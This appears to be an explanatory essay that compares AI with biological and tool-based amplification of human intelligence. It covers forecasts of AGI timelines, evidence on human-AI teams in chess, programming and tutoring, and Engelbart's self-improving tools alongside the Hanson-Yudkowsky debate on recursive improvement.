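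Evidence on how much tampering a brain can tolerate varies with the method. Bostrom cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants lost some verbal fluency, selective attention and verbal memory compared with a control group, which supports Yudkowsky's worry about surgery. But genetic differences already produce people of widely varying ability, and the most able are not generally insane. Some improvement must therefore be possible within the existing human range, though nobody knows what happens far beyond it.

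Yudkowsky's point about time has held up best, because a child would still take about twenty years to grow up even if every experiment succeeded.

### AI without a theory of intelligence

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky compared some early neural network researchers to alchemists because he thought they expected a wonderful result without being able to explain why their process should produce it. They believed that a network would become intelligent if they trained it with backpropagation, a method that works out how to adjust each connection to reduce the network's errors. Developers now use backpropagation to train the most capable AI systems, and they still can't explain in much detail how those systems think.

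If people can build capable AI without understanding intelligence, Yudkowsky's conclusion about timing is stronger, because they can build it sooner than if they had to work out a theory first. Redesigning a living brain would still seem to require that theory. In 1783 the Montgolfier brothers launched a hot-air balloon while believing that smoke contained a special gas that lifted it. The balloon flew anyway, but misunderstanding flight would have been a much bigger problem for someone trying to enlarge a bird.

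Daniel Kokotajlo gives a general reason why AI could arrive first in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. He argues that the brain's complexity and mysteriousness are almost no evidence that powerful AI is difficult to build, because evolution typically makes things complicated even when a simple, easily understood design would work almost as well for human purposes.

Yudkowsky had allowed that people might build AI they didn't understand. He described a path to global catastrophe in which researchers accumulate working algorithms, much as natural selection accumulates mutations, without any deep understanding of the combined system. Developers' actual methods were closer to this than to the careful engineering he hoped for.

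Deep learning weakens Eliezer Yudkowsky's case that AI might be the safer route. He argued that people could design an AI for stable self-improvement, with multiple precautions and wide margins of safety that evolution never gave the brain. Engineers can't easily design such margins into a system they don't understand. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares maintain that intelligence can be understood in principle, but acknowledge that researchers are far from understanding it.

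The lack of a theory could still slow AI development. If training stopped producing better systems, developers might not know what was missing. So far they have usually been able to find out by experiment, and AI systems have continued to improve quickly in 2026.

### Bostrom's comparison of the routes

By 2014 Bostrom had compared AI with biological enhancement, implants, better organisations and emulation. He thought AI might plausibly reach true superintelligence first, but stressed that he had no strong opinion about when.

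Bostrom did not think evolution proved AI to be easy. Some writers had argued that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, engineers should manage it before long. He estimated that a computer would need 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second to rerun the evolution of nervous systems in a year, a speed that would be out of reach even after another century of progress at the usual rate. Programmers aiming for intelligence could avoid much of evolution's waste, but he couldn't say whether this would cut the computation by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

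The evidence from evolution is also subject to a selection effect. Even if intelligent life evolves on only one planet in an enormous number, everyone who asks how likely it was to evolve will be living on such a planet. The history of life on Earth therefore shows that intelligence is possible, but not that it is easy to produce. The same effect weakens Good's inference from the lizard.

Bostrom was confident that biological enhancement could work. He thought that genetic methods might eventually make the average person more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, and that this would be enough for at least weak forms of superintelligence. But he expected it to be slow: five to ten years to gather enough genetic data, ten years for many parents to start using the technique, and twenty to twenty-five years for their children to grow up and begin productive work. That adds up to 35 to 45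 years, or 2049 to 2059 if counted from 2014. Editing genes in adult brains would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but it would require changing many cells in an organ that had already developed.

Enhanced people would also speed up AI research, as Bostrom wrote in The Conversation. He added in the book that they might build intelligent machines even if unenhanced people could not.

He considered implants an unlikely source of superintelligence. The human retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and people are limited mainly by how quickly they can make sense of information rather than how quickly they receive it. To remove that limit, an implant would have to take over the work of almost the whole brain. It would then be an AGI, and its makers could avoid surgery by running it outside the skull.

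Bostrom gave emulation some chance of being the quickest route, because it needs better microscopes, software and computers but no great theoretical discovery. In 2014 he was fairly sure that it would not succeed within about fifteen years. Even if emulation then advanced quickly, he expected AI to arrive first. Researchers would emulate small pieces of brain tissue before a whole brain. If they worked out from one piece how the cortex learns, a programmer could use that principle in an AI without waiting to scan the rest.

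He called the result "neuromorphic" AI, meaning AI that borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a particular brain. In The Conversation, he described this as an undesirable way to succeed because programmers could build such a system without fully understanding it. He compared them to a student who copies a classmate's exam answers.

AI developers have borrowed ideas from the brain without needing to wait for emulation research. Neural networks take their basic idea from neurons, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, draws partly on psychologists' theories of how animals learn. Developers then improved both mainly by using more data and computing power and by running many experiments. Bostrom was probably right that partial emulations would help AI before anyone emulated a whole brain, but AI has advanced so much without them that the point now matters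 less.

### Copying, speed and editing

Digital minds have some advantages over biological ones, regardless of how intelligent each is. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. In an earlier draft, they explained that they focused on digital intelligence rather than enhanced people because its advantages, such as the ability to be copied, made it likely to lead to an intelligence explosion.

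Developers may need years of research to produce the first AI of a given ability, but they can produce the second by copying a file and finding a computer to run it on. The copy has the original's training as well as its design. Nobody can copy an enhanced scientist this way. A clone would have her genome but would start as a baby and have to learn physics from the beginning.

Digital minds can also be faster. Bostrom noted that transistors in 2014 already operated ten million times faster than neurons. An AI won't necessarily think ten million times faster, since it may need many more operations to reach the same conclusion. But it speeds up whenever its owners move it to better hardware, whereas neurons work at much the same speed in every generation.

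The third advantage is that developers can edit an AI, test the new version and go back to the old one if the change made it worse. A bad result wastes only some computing time. Editing a deep learning model is less precise than editing ordinary software, because developers don't know what most of the individual numbers in the network do. They usually change the model's behaviour by training it further. But they can still try many variations in the time a medical researcher would need to get permission for one trial.

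Editing does more than copying or speed to bring the first human-level AI closer, because it speeds up research. Copying and speed matter more once that AI exists. Suppose a hundred brilliant enhanced adults started work in the same year that a company finished training an equally able AI. Within weeks the company could be running as many copies as its computers allowed. Another hundred enhanced adults would take twenty years to appear unless their parents had already conceived them. A million copies would be worth less than a million different people, because they would share the same blind spots, but they would still be worth far more than a hundred people.

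### When forecasters expect it

The surveys of AI experts that Bostrom reported in 2014 defined "human-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The combined median estimate was a 10% chance of such a machine by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Respondents also gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years of human-level AI, and a 10% chance that it would follow within two. Bostrom thought they should have put more weight on both very late dates for human-level AI and a short interval between it and superintelligence.

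A later panel considered a much harder milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and the benchmark is how well professionals performed in 2025. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked its panelists how likely it is that, before 2100, most of them will agree that such a system exists, and in what year they would expect this if it happens.

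The median expert gave an 80% probability that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, they put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events, also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047 under the same assumption. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and 20% by 2039. These figures are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers.

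The panel also forecast near-term AI progress using the 80% time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model succeeds at 80% of the time.

| Who made the forecast | What they predicted | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the surveys Bostrom reported (2014) | A machine that does most professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
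| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (2026) | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Its superforecasters (2026) | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Its experts (2026) | An 80% time horizon of eight hours | 2030 |
| Its superforecasters (2026) | The same | 2028 |

The near-term forecasts look too slow. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. In November, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate after May, it would have passed eight hours in about five months rather than four years.

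An earlier round of the same panel produced a similar result. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. In November 2026, mathematicians had a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, that was found with AI. This suggests that the experts had underestimated the pace of progress, though one early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast. Murphy and colleagues noted that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent.

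Forecasters who follow AI closely tended to shorten their timelines in 2026. The AI Futures Model forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the model's developers had slightly shortened their timelines and felt somewhat more confident in them. An Automated Coder would matter a great deal for AI research, but it is a much narrower milestone than AGI as the panel defines it.

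FutureSearch (2026) tracked individual forecasters' timelines for AGI, defined as AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. In 2025 only one of them, Benjamin Todd, had moved his forecast earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Some of the forecasters were using other definitions, and people who read one another's work may change their minds together, so this is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

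None of these forecasts covers people with amplified intelligence, but the time children take to grow up allows a rough comparison. If a powerful genetic method became available in 2035, the first children born with its help would start work around 2058, at about age 22. The expert panel's answers imply roughly an even chance that AGI will exist by then, which would leave the genetic route a real chance of producing exceptional adults first. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, however, those children will not have been born yet. Progress during 2026 has outpaced the panel's near-term forecasts, which makes the earlier dates more believable and the genetic route less likely to come first.

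## The case that people and machines advance as one system

Some writers think amplification and AI advance together, although the arguments for each treat them as rival routes. In their view, the strongest thinker at any stage is a person working with the best machine available, so every better machine also makes people more capable.

If people and machines advance as one system, removing the person from a human-machine team should make its results worse. Experiments can test this by comparing the team with the machine alone. A comparison with the unaided person would show only whether the machine is useful.

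### Licklider's working day

Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) is the classic statement of the idea. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes partnerships like the one between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva feeds inside the fig, and neither species can survive without the other. Licklider hoped that people and computers would soon be nearly as close, and that together they would think "as no human brain has ever thought".

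His evidence came partly from a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise the same way. He spent several hours converting the data, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often chose problems according to how much clerical work they needed.

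Licklider acknowledged that one man's informal records can't establish a general figure. But suppose he was typical, and a computer did all the clerical work instantly while he did the remaining 15% at his old speed. He would get through about 6.7 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.15). For a hundredfold gain, he would have to reduce his own share to 1%. This calculation leaves out the problems he had avoided because of the clerical work, where the benefit might be much greater. Still, if a team has to wait for a person to do a fixed share of the thinking, a faster computer can speed it up only to a limit.

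Licklider divided the work as follows:

| People | Computers |
|---|---|
| Set the goals and supply the motivation | Turn hypotheses into models and test them against data |
| Ask questions and form hypotheses | Answer questions, run simulations and plot graphs |
| Choose the criteria and judge the results | Calculate, search and do other routine work |
| Deal with very unlikely situations | Help with diagnosis and pattern recognition, in a secondary role |

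Licklider contrasted this partnership with "semi-automatic" systems, in which the operators mainly do what engineers could not automate. A partnership can gradually turn into a semi-automatic system as its computer improves. AI models now form hypotheses and judge results, two of the jobs he gave to people, and they are no longer secondary to people at recognising patterns.

Licklider thought machines might eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, and he was willing to concede them "dominance in the distant future". Before that, he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980, so Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen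 might be ten or five hundred. He saw the partnership as a stage on the way to AI, and that stage has lasted much longer than the study group's estimate implied.

### Tools that change how people think

Licklider mostly wanted to hand tedious work to a computer. Carter and Nielsen, in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, call this kind of help cognitive outsourcing. A Go player who asks a program for the best move is outsourcing the decision. Carter and Nielsen are more interested in cognitive transformation, in which a tool changes the ideas and operations people use to think. People who have learned algebra can think about geometry in ways that were impossible before Descartes connected the two subjects in 1637.

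Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts learns to describe a character with 40 numbers instead of the 4,096 pixels in its image. The tool averages the numbers for several bold fonts and subtracts the average for several ordinary ones. Adding the difference to another font's numbers makes that font bolder. This works better than thickening every line, which would soon fill in the space at the top of a capital A. The network has learned from professional designs to keep that space open by moving the crossbar down.

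Users can create other operations by choosing their own examples, such as fonts with and without serifs. Carter and Nielsen hoped that people would absorb such operations into their ordinary thinking. They expected the best new tools to seem strange at first. When Richard Feynman presented his diagrams for particle physics at a 1948 workshop, he mystified an audience that had just acclaimed Julian Schwinger's conventional algebra. The two methods were mathematically equivalent, but physicists later found Feynman's more powerful.

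People with better ways of thinking might build better AI, which would help them invent still better ways of thinking. Carter and Nielsen called the possible result "a Singularity in humanity's range of thought", but they considered the loop extremely speculative. They also accepted that machines might eventually exceed people at most or all cognitive tasks, but thought cognitive transformation would still be worth pursuing, much as people enjoy learning chess although machines play it better. Their argument is a good reason to build such tools, but it doesn't support the claim that a person with a machine will remain the strongest thinker.

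AI products have since developed mostly in the other direction. Someone who asks a chatbot for an essay or a working program can get one without learning a new way to think about the subject. The essay *Cognitive Artifacts* describes the abacus and Arabic numerals as tools that people can internalise, so that they calculate better even without the tool. A chatbot can also teach, but only if the user wants to learn as well as get an answer.

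### Chess teams

Chess provided the most famous evidence for human-machine teams. In 1993, when programs could already beat almost every human player, Vinge suggested that tournaments should admit such teams. He asked how much work had been done on using the programs' power to help a person achieve "something even better". Tournaments had helped people develop chess computers, and he thought they might do the same for teams.

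Garry Kasparov tried pairing players with computers in June 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue. He played six games in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, each with a PC running chess software beside him. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that the software protected both players from tactical blunders, so they could concentrate on strategy. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, and he concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Six games are too few to be sure of this, and because no computer played alone, the match couldn't show whether the teams were stronger than their software.

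A 2005 "freestyle" tournament on the website Playchess allowed that comparison, because people could enter in any combination with computers. The favourites included Hydra, a chess supercomputer with two entries running on 16 and 32 processors. Neither reached the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with US chess ratings of 1685 and 1398. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they used three computers and four chess programs. In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster 2.5–1.5, though he had a strong colleague and computers of his own. Some people suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping the amateurs, but he denied it.

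Kasparov credited the winners' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into particular positions. He concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer and strong players who used their computers less well. Many people have since repeated this as a general rule about AI, but the evidence was one tournament, with a final of only four games. A programmer could also automate the process of comparing several programs and giving difficult positions more time.

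Teams did well in most of the freestyle tournaments held over the next three years, but their advantage didn't last. In a 2017 freestyle event with $20,000 in prizes, a computer program finished first and the best human-machine team came third.

### What a person adds to a modern chess engine

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, used simulated teams to investigate when a weaker partner helps. ("Centaur" is chess players' name for a human-machine team.) One member was Maia, a program that imitates human players and had the strength of a good amateur. The other was Leela, which had learned by playing against itself. When they agreed on a move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a "manager" program chose between their suggestions. Shoresh and Loewenstein scored a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and tested each arrangement in 1,000 games against the chess engine Stockfish.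 These were the results when Maia and Leela were almost equally strong:

| Arrangement | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a chess engine with a shallow search | 0.48 |
| Best team managed by the same engine with a deeper search | 0.50 |
| Team managed by a network that had learned which member to trust | 0.54 |
| Team managed by a program that could simulate the opponent's replies | 0.80 |

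The team was therefore better than either member, and for the manager, information about the players mattered more than skill at chess. However, a strong manager does not by itself justify forming a team, since the engine with its deepest search would have scored 0.94 by playing its own moves.

The benefit shrank when Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced Leela with stronger versions. In the more unequal teams, neither the chess engine nor the trained network did better than Leela alone. The manager that could simulate the opponent still found useful moves from Maia, which Shoresh and Loewenstein took as a sign of considerable untapped potential. But this manager could test both moves against the opponent's actual program, so it might benefit from almost any second suggestion. Its success doesn't show that a real player could tell when to overrule a much stronger engine.

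Today's teams would be even more unequal. According to TechSpot, Stockfish has a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player. If both ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in a hundred games. The comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines.

Correspondence chess gives people the best chance to contribute, because they have days to consider a move. Its rules allow engines, so the leading players have in effect become human-machine teams. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to win by doing better research than his opponents. In a 2017 game he played a new twelfth move that people and engines had missed because it seemed at first to lose a piece. A month later the former world champion Viswanathan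 Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

Edwards says that engines based on neural networks changed everything. He won the 32nd world correspondence championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with a margin of twelve. In one game of his final, Edwards spent 37 moves manoeuvring his opponent into advancing a pawn. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is long enough for a player to claim a draw, so he had to change his plan, and the game still ended in a draw.

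Ten people shared the title in the next championship. Of its 136 games, 126 were draws, and the other ten were wins only because a player had died (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

These draws don't quite prove that the players contributed nothing. If perfect chess is a draw, as many experts suspect, two sufficiently strong teams will always draw, and nobody can tell from the result who found the moves. But a person can evidently no longer improve on an engine enough to beat another person who has one. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) argues that as machines improve, the human contribution can move to another part of the work instead of disappearing. Professional chess players now do much of their work with engines before the game, then play without them. This preserves an interesting competition between people, but engines are still stronger than any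 of them. Kasparov later called the years of real competition with machines "a tiny dot on the historical timeline", as quoted by Collins in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*.

### Experiments on human-machine teams

Chess is unusual because machines became so much better than people at the whole game. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looks at other kinds of work. It combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did the same task. On average, the teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two was better alone.

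The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Type of experiment | Team compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 SD |
| Creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 SD, but too uncertain to rule out zero |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 SD |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 SD |

Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate the last two rows. When people had to identify birds in photographs, they were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems examined by Vaccaro and colleagues. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

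This pattern supports the idea of a combined system only while people are better than the AI. If the AI goes from slightly worse than its user to much better, a useful partnership can become harmful, even if the user is as skilled as before.

Most of those experiments used simple classifiers, and almost all came before today's AI models. The same researchers had hoped that generative AI would make better teams, since creative tasks had produced the most encouraging results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, the pattern was much the same as before, with teams scoring 0.53 SD higher than people working alone but 0.35 SD lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers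 caution that other features of those experiments might explain this.

More than 90% of the 1,955 comparisons in *AutoAnalysis* did not measure the AI alone, so they can't show whether the person helped it. The review also includes only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to test outdated models. The 2024 analysis may understate the value of teams because it left out any task that people or AI could not do alone, and teams might be most valuable on those tasks.

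People can lower a team's performance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) mentions that they may accept a wrong answer because the system seems authoritative, or reject a correct one because they don't understand it. They may also stop paying attention after seeing many accurate answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that where an AI is already stronger at decisions that people can check, human involvement has repeatedly made results worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully.

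People can still contribute by being different from AI models. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), mixed groups of people and AI agents had an average best score of 87.8 on a creative search task. Groups of copies of one AI model scored about 65, and groups that combined two models scored 72.8. Combining models produced roughly a third of the improvement that came from adding people. Developers may be able to get more of that improvement by making their AI agents more varied, but in this experiment people supplied something the models lacked.

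### Programmers and an algorithm for 3-SAT

Programming is a useful test because developers have adopted AI so widely. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR chose at random whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. People can therefore be badly wrong about whether a machine is making them more productive.

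METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested a speedup instead. Developers from the original trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thought these figures were probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some didn't submit the tasks they expected it to help with most.

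Neither trial measured how well the AI would have done alone. That comparison became more important during 2026. In November, METR reported that models working on their own usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Developers have largely lost their advantage over the model on well-specified tasks, though they can still be essential when a client has only a vague idea of what a program should do.

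Some intellectual advances no longer need a human partner, even at the hardest step. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true or false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Many computer scientists believed that every algorithm for it must take exponential time in the worst case. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of a faster algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the exponential-time conjecture, and OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, so verifying the result did not require a person to read every line.

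People had posed the problem decades earlier, and researchers published simpler proofs within days, so the whole history could count as a joint achievement of people and machines. But so could anything an AI does, because people built the machines and wrote much of their training data. If "one system" includes a machine that makes the discovery alone, the view no longer predicts that teams will do better than machines.

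This one algorithm shows that Licklider's interim has already ended for at least some important problems, though mathematicians may still have something to add on others.

### Whether the person becomes abler

A team of a person and a machine can improve without the person improving. One way to check whether the person has improved is to test them without the machine. By this measure, a student who learns algebra from an AI tutor has improved, while a student who has the tutor do the homework has not.

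Trials of AI tutors in 2026 produced both gains and losses. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress in Sierra Leone. A gain of that size would move an average student to about the 60th percentile, though the strongest students gained most.

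*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same courses at a US university, some with access to an AI tutor and some without. Across 30 instructors, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Teachers led the sessions in the Sierra Leone trial, which may explain part of the difference in results, but the two trials also involved different students and subjects. A third trial, in 18 Tennessee middle schools, found only small gains, and the students seldom used the tutor.

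The design of the tutor also matters. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints prepared with teachers, rather than giving answers, did 127% better in practice but only about as well as the students without AI on the exam.

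Adults who are learning new skills can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who could not. Participants who asked the AI for explanations tended to learn more than those who just had it write the code.

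Experts may also lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics adopted AI to 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in patients or workload might account for some of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, it is a particular problem for teams that rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes.

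Chess again provides the best evidence of a lasting benefit. Kasparov describes how cheap software gave children a top-level opponent at home, even in countries with few coaches. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at 15 in 1958, and nobody did so younger until 1991. By 2010 players had beaten Fischer's record another twenty times, and the youngest was 12. Kasparov also thought computers had freed players from old dogmas about which moves look right. These players kept what they learned when they played without a computer, so training with machines had improved their own play, although they have still fallen further behind the machines.

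## Whether self-improvement compounds in people as it does in machines

Chess software made a generation of children stronger players, but few of them grew up to write stronger chess software, so the benefit did not compound. In the 1960s, Engelbart tried to start a form of self-improvement that would compound. The economist Robin Hanson later used the result of Engelbart's attempt to question whether machines would do any better.

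### Engelbart's plan

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, argued that nobody solves problems with a bare brain. People also rely on:

- language, meaning the concepts they use to divide up the world and the symbols that stand for them
- artefacts, the objects with which they handle things and symbols
- methods, the procedures they follow
- training, which makes them skilled at using all the rest

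Engelbart treated the whole combination as one system, in which changing any part could make a person more capable. To show what a worse artefact would do, he tied a brick to a pencil and wrote with it, slowly and clumsily. He suggested that if pencils had always been that heavy, governments and businesses would have kept records very differently, and people would have worked out fewer complicated arguments on paper.

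He thought that a small improvement could spread in the same way. Writing a memo depends on composing sentences, which depends on forming letters, so a faster way to form letters can change how people do everything that depends on it. He imagined a writing machine that let its user rearrange old text and insert new text at once. Someone who could reorder a draft that easily might manage more complicated ideas, because disorganized, half-finished thoughts would be less of a burden.

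The research programme had what Engelbart called a "regenerative" feature. He recommended augmenting computer programmers first because they solve hard problems, already know computers, and are helped largely by tools for making other tools. The researchers could therefore use each result to speed up their next piece of research. In later work, Engelbart distinguished between improving an organisation's work and getting better at making improvements. He thought most organisations neglected the second, even though its benefits would compound.

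### What his laboratory built

Engelbart tested the plan at the Stanford Research Institute, mostly with government money. His team invented the computer mouse and built NLS, a system that let people edit text on a screen, link documents and work on the same file from different terminals. The programmers were their own test subjects, since they used NLS to write and document NLS.

In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Over ninety minutes he edited documents with the mouse, followed links between them, and shared a screen with a colleague who appeared by video from the laboratory. Most of the audience had never seen any of this.

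Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Some members joined Xerox's new research centre nearby, where they helped develop the windows and icons that ordinary users eventually got. Engelbart's own users had also had to learn a great deal. He gave them a small keyset to play in chords with one hand while the other held the mouse. The history article *Douglas Carl Engelbart* notes that the keyset never became nearly as popular as the mouse.

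*A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, on the website of the institute that continues Engelbart's work, says that researchers and the market took a very different path and fell far short of what he had proposed. If so, nobody has tested the plan properly. A few dozen people using 1960s computers may have been too small a trial, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a self-improvement loop failed or ran out of money.

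### Hanson's question and Yudkowsky's answer

In November 2008 Hanson asked the readers of his blog to imagine that they were venture capitalists. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to use each improvement to make the next, keep the best ones secret, and emerge only when it can undercut most of the world's industries. Hanson wanted to know what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the long exchange that followed. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in an AI's ability.)

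Tools often help improve other tools, but according to Hanson a burst of mutual improvement usually fades quickly. He counted at most three in human history that substantially changed how fast the world economy grows. Engelbart came closer to trying UberTool's plan than anyone else that Hanson knew of. Engelbart saw very early that computer tools were especially good for improving one another, knew in detail what they would look like, and led a skilled team for years. The team still didn't become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to improve itself and take over the world if it would have been silly to expect this of Engelbart's team.

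Yudkowsky's first reaction was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" After reading the start of Engelbart's report he took the comparison more seriously, but replied that the improvements had never reached the brains that did the work. Most thinking happens in parts of the brain that people can't observe. Engelbart's tools helped people handle the words on a page, which are only the visible result of that thinking. A writer would still have to come up with good sentences and arguments in the usual way. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of writing effort spent struggling with the typewriter, an expected 20% gain in productivity would shrink to 2%.

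Yudkowsky described the problem using k, which in nuclear physics is the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. For tools, k is how much further improvement each unit of improvement leads to. If k is 0.5, the total improvement is eventually twice the original (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on), and if k is 0.9, it is ten times the original. In both cases the process dies out, because it only keeps going if k is at least 1. Yudkowsky's example was a 50% boost in productivity that leads to a further 10% and then a further 1%. Together these raise productivity by about 67%, which is a useful gain but not an explosion.

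Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered with the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Running the compiler on its own code may make it 50% faster. But it still makes the same changes to every program as before, so running it on itself again achieves nothing. A large gain in productivity doesn't compound unless it also makes the next gain easier to find.

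Engelbart's team also depended on the rest of the world, buying its computers and electricity from companies it couldn't improve. Yudkowsky calculated that if a team creates 1% of the progress it uses, making the team 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%.

Hanson had given his own explanation before Yudkowsky replied. He doubted that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had time-travelled to see a modern computer. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few important ones, and the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use them. If Hanson was right, a single AI that understood its own design perfectly would still lack most of the insights it needed to improve itself.

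Both explanations fit Engelbart's history, and AI's development since 2008 has given some support to each. Capable AI turned out to need an enormous amount of detailed knowledge, which developers supplied by training models on vast datasets, and no small team produced capable AI in isolation. But a company with one capable model can run thousands of copies of it to search for small insights in parallel, whereas Engelbart could not copy his programmers.

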